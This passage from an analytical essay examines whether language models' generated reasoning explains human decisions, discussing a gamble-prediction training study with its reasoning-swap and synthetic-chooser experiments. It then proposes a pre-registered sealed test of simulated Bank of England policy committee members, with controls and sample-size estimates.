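| Original | The trained model's | 0.0212 | 15 points |
| Trained to reason | The original model's | 0.0695 | 26 points |
| Two models trained without reasoning | None | 0.0144 and 0.0155 | 12 points |
| Original | Written by those two models | 0.0785 and 0.0728 | 27 to 28 points |

The swaps are good evidence that the written reasoning affected the prediction. The trained model predicted no better than the original model when it was given the original's reasoning. The last two rows also support Wang's first premise. Models trained without reasoning predicted just as well as the one trained to reason, but the reasoning they gave when Zhu and colleagues asked for it did not help the original model.

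It is less clear which part of the reasoning helped. Zhu and colleagues removed the formatted prediction, but they list final predictions among the common steps in the reasoning itself. Some of the swapped texts may therefore still have contained the answer along with the argument for it.

Twenty volunteers, mostly researchers and graduate students, also judged which of two pieces of reasoning was more reasonable. They preferred the trained model's reasoning in 61.5 per cent of comparisons. This fairly modest preference is evidence of plausibility.

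Wang credits the study with predicting choices and generating rationales, and perhaps with suggesting mechanisms worth testing. But several explanations fit the same choices. Someone who turns down a gamble may dislike losses, dislike risk in general, or have compared the average payoffs. Finding loss aversion in a rationale doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a narrator who had seen the prediction could mention it just as fluently. To support a claim about losses, Wang would want gambles for which these explanations predict different choices, or the same gamble described once as a gain and once as a loss.

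This reply overlooks part of the study. Wang suggests testing whether a model can recover a decision rule that researchers already know, and Zhu and colleagues ran three experiments of roughly this kind. They replaced people's choices with artificial ones and trained the model again:

- When the artificial choosers always took the option with the higher average payoff, the reasoning soon concentrated on average payoffs, though it still occasionally mentioned risk aversion.
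- When the choices were random, the model learned to predict 50 per cent every time, and its reasoning turned into gibberish.
- When the choosers simply tended to prefer the option with fewer possible outcomes, the reward for accuracy rose towards 0.97 out of 1. Complexity aversion, the correct explanation, rose from about 16th to about 6th among the mechanisms the reasoning mentioned.

The first two results show that the reasoning responds to the data, which it would not do if the model were only reciting textbook theories. The third result is the most informative, and it supports Wang's view. The model predicted almost perfectly but mentioned about five irrelevant mechanisms more often than the real one. The ranking may be a little unfair, since OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled the mechanisms and may have given some mentions of complexity other labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the prompt,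 which still described the task as one about human choices, encouraged the familiar explanations.

This also weakens one of Zhu and colleagues' conclusions about people. In the main experiment, average payoffs and risk aversion each accounted for roughly a third of the reasoning steps, and they suggest that theorists should pay more attention to rational explanations of choice. But if the model can mention irrelevant mechanisms more often than the true one, how often it mentions a mechanism is weak evidence of how much that mechanism matters in human decisions.

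Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training probably brings out theories the model already contains. A model trained before psychologists developed prospect theory, a leading account of how people treat gains and losses, would be unlikely to discover it. The study also explains the share of people who chose each option, not any one person's choice, and it does not compare the model's reasoning with the reasons people gave. A simulated rate-setter faces a harder test, because its rationale has to explain one person's decision and match the reasons that person gave.

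### Would human explanations pass?

People's own accounts of their decisions are often incomplete or wrong. Wang sees this as a reason to ask for evidence from both people and models, and argues that this doesn't hold models to a higher standard, because psychologists don't take people's reports at face value either.

That reply is sound, but people and models also start from different positions. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, participants judged what had influenced their choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice. A model simulating Megan Greene is in the observer's position. It may also make different errors than a person would. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared generated reasoning with what students said while solving problems, and describes the models in its subtitle as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident".

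A fairer comparison is with a historian or a financial journalist, who also explains other people's decisions from outside. A historian cannot test an explanation by rerunning 1972 without Nixon. Wang accepts that purely observational work may often justify only a hypothesis, and this strict standard would apply to much history and journalism as well as to models. But a generated rationale, however good, adds no new evidence about the decision because it only rearranges what the model already had, whereas a historian can add evidence by finding a tape or a letter.

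### Official justifications as a target

Some of this difficulty disappears if the aim is to reproduce the official justification, whatever the actual motive. This aim is reasonable when the decision maker is a public body. Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee answer to Parliament for the reasons they give. The Treasury Committee can ask Huw Pill to defend his stated views on wage bargaining, but not a motive he has never mentioned.

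Other people also act on the stated reasons. In *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, Bailey (2025) presented the individual paragraphs as part of a "new and improved package of communication". Six days later, investors and other market participants largely welcomed the package, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting* (2025). Someone who could forecast the paragraphs would know something useful about how the Bank would defend its decision.

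Stated reasons can also influence later votes. In February 2026, Andrew Bailey promised to keep asking whether a cut was justified. He would have found it awkward to ignore that promise in March, even if some other consideration had decided his February vote.

The opposing view is that this target rewards imitation of official prose. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November repeats, in almost the same words, that the price pressures building up in the economy are "now sufficient to warrant an increase". A model could imitate this wording and score well against eight members who voted for the same increase without having learned what distinguished any of them.

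Better scoring can deal with much of that problem by comparing reasons instead of wording and by using colleagues who cast the same vote as a control, but it cannot account for reasons that members leave out. If developers trained simulated members to match published paragraphs, the models would learn to omit loyalty to the chair or political pressure, because real members omit them. Researchers who then used the simulation to study political pressure would get rationales that were least informative on that subject.

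The official justification is a proper target for a model meant to forecast or summarise what a member says, but not for one meant to reveal why the member voted. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating generated explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. Justifications can be treated the same way, as long as nobody presents a generated argument as the member's own without checking.

### Applying the requirements to one member

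In the Bank of England's February minutes, Greene wanted to see firms and households lower their inflation expectations before any further rate cut, a condition that a researcher could test. A rationale could therefore try to identify the information Greene used, by claiming that the vote depended on those expectations. A rival explanation is that Greene is generally cautious about cutting and would have found another reason to wait if expectations had fallen.

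Ruling out rationalisers is hard because Greene's colleagues made similar arguments. By a rough count, Greene gave eight reasons for holding rates and Clare Lombardelli gave six. Five appear in both paragraphs: wage growth may stay too high, productivity may disappoint, unused capacity may do little to lower inflation, current rates are hardly restraining the economy, and cutting too fast is the worse mistake. The two members therefore share five of nine distinct reasons, an overlap of 0.56. Another coder might count differently, but on this count a simulated Greene that scored 0.56 against the real one would match her no better than Lombardelli's own reasons do.

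Testing the two accounts against each other would require a meeting at which expectations had fallen but other arguments for caution remained. If Greene then voted to cut, as forecast in writing beforehand, that would support the account based on expectations. No such meeting took place in 2026. Energy prices rose sharply, and Greene voted for an increase in June, which fits both accounts.

The same difficulty affects the whole committee. Six members who had opposed an increase in September voted for one in November. According to the Monetary Policy Report, at least two developments had strengthened the case for an increase. Energy prices had risen further since July, and the economy had been more resilient than the Bank expected. Either could have changed a member's mind, and because both happened over the same period, the votes cannot show which one did.

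Any successful explanation would be narrow. It might cover how Greene decided whether to cut rates in 2026, but not how Greene would respond to a banking crisis, let alone how the other eight members think.

### A sealed test at the Bank of England

The test proposed here, which no one has run, would show whether simulated members can anticipate the reasons that real members will publish. Researchers would seal each simulated member's vote and reasons before the real ones became public, so the model could not have copied them from the minutes or memorized them in training.

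The timetable makes this practical. MNI's *Bank of England Meeting* (2026) says members vote at 5 pm on Wednesday and the Bank publishes the decision at noon on Thursday. The researchers would have to seal their files before the vote. The Bank's next announcement is on 17 December 2026, so a rehearsal could take place on the 16th.

1. Before the first meeting, the researchers fix the model, the personas, the prompts, the list of reason codes and the scoring rules. Each persona contains only documents from before the meeting.
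2. Each of the nine simulated members answers 20 times, giving a vote and a rationale of about 200 words with its main reason marked. It also forecasts what change in the data would change its vote. A rule chosen in advance selects one rationale for scoring.
3. The researchers publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the contents. They release the file itself after the Bank publishes its minutes.
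4. An assistant removes names and references to the Bank's numbered boxes, then mixes the real and generated paragraphs. Two coders who have not read the minutes record the reasons in each one, with their direction.
5. The coders also guess which paragraphs are real. If they usually guess correctly, the coding wasn't blind, and the researchers have to say so.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking language models to explain themselves can change their choices between gambles, although more than half of the reasoning models it tested were stable. The researchers should therefore decide in advance whether to ask for the vote or the reasons first. They should also ask for the vote alone in a second set of runs, to see whether asking for reasons changes the vote.

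Staff analysis is a bigger obstacle. In February the members had "generally been influenced more by new Bank staff analysis" than by the latest data, and the Bank published much of that analysis alongside the minutes. A simulated Sarah Breeden could not have cited a study of wage bargaining that was not yet public. Four of the eight meetings each year come with a Monetary Policy Report, and the sealed reasons would probably do worse at those. The researchers could report the two kinds of meeting separately. They could also run a second version on Thursday afternoon, without internet access, using the Report's analysis but leaving out the summary and overview because they would reveal the decision.

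### Controls and what the results would mean

The researchers would make three comparisons for each sealed rationale. In the wrong-member control, they would score it against the reasons given by the member's colleagues who cast the same vote at the same meeting. February's five votes to hold and four to cut allow 120 × 24, or 2,880, ways of pairing simulated and real members within the two groups. If the correct pairing gives a higher average overlap than at least 95 per cent of the others, the match is unlikely to be luck. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* used a related method, with 10,000 random reshufflings. A lone dissenter has to be left out because no colleague cast the same vote.

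The last-meeting control uses the real member's previous vote and paragraph as the forecast. It is hard to beat only when little changes between meetings. It would have predicted eight of the nine members' votes correctly in February, but at most three in November, when, as Popowicz reported, the vote on an increase went from 3–6 against to 8–1 in favor.

In the told-the-vote control, or narrator test, the same model is given the real vote and generates a justification for it without seeing the minutes. Even if these reasons match the member's as well as the sealed reasons do, the sealed reasons could still accurately predict what the member would say.

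| Result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Sealed votes beat the last-meeting control, including when members change their votes | The model predicts members' votes |
| Sealed reasons match the member no better than they match colleagues who voted the same way | The model writes a typical rationale for that vote |
| Sealed reasons match the member better than colleagues, but the member's previous paragraph does just as well | The model knows the member's usual views |
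| Sealed reasons beat both the wrong-member and last-meeting controls | The model anticipates the reasons the member will state |
| Forecasts of what would change a member's vote keep coming true, and do better than forecasts based on told-the-vote reasons | The model may have a limited explanation of that member's votes |

The researchers should score reasons even when the sealed vote is wrong, because a simulated Bailey could give all of Bailey's February reasons and still weigh them wrongly.

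Only the last row is relevant to explanation in Wang's sense, and it would still require meetings at which rival explanations predict different votes. Transcripts of the 2027 policy meetings would provide a further check by showing whether members argued there as they did in their paragraphs. The Bank releases transcripts after about eight years, so on the present schedule these should appear in January 2036.

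### How many meetings the test needs

Since the nine paragraphs from one meeting are not independent, it is safer to average the results for each meeting and count meetings. Let δ be the smallest advantage over same-vote colleagues that the researchers want to detect, and s the standard deviation of that advantage from one meeting to the next. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of meetings is roughly

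n = 7.84 × s² / δ² + 2

The added 2 allows for having to estimate s from a small sample. If σ is the standard deviation for a single member and ρ is the correlation between members at the same meeting, then with nine members

s² = σ² × (1 + 8ρ) / 9

Nobody has measured these quantities for simulated committee members. Assuming a σ of 0.25 gives these estimates:

| Advantage in overlap to detect | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 |
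|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12 meetings (1.5 years) | 21 meetings (2.6 years) |
| 0.05 | 42 meetings (just over 5 years) | 76 meetings (9.5 years) |

Establishing a clear advantage would therefore take about two years, and establishing a slight one might take longer than some members serve on the committee. Testing a single member for an advantage of 0.10 would take about 51 meetings, or more than six years. The calculation also treats meetings as independent, which is optimistic because the same nine people attend each time.

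The researchers could replace the assumed figures before starting. The Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), which covered the meeting that ended on 5 November 2025, was the first set of minutes with individual paragraphs. Eight more meetings had followed by November 2026, which makes about 81 paragraphs. The model may have seen some of these in training, so they are unsuitable for the test, but the researchers could use them to train the coders and to measure how much members' reasons overlap with one another's and with their own from meeting to meeting.

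A model frozen for two years would be badly out of date by the end, so the researchers might add newer models at fixed dates and analyse each one separately. Each new model would need its own series of meetings. Generating more rationales per meeting would not shorten the wait, because the committee decides only eight times a year.
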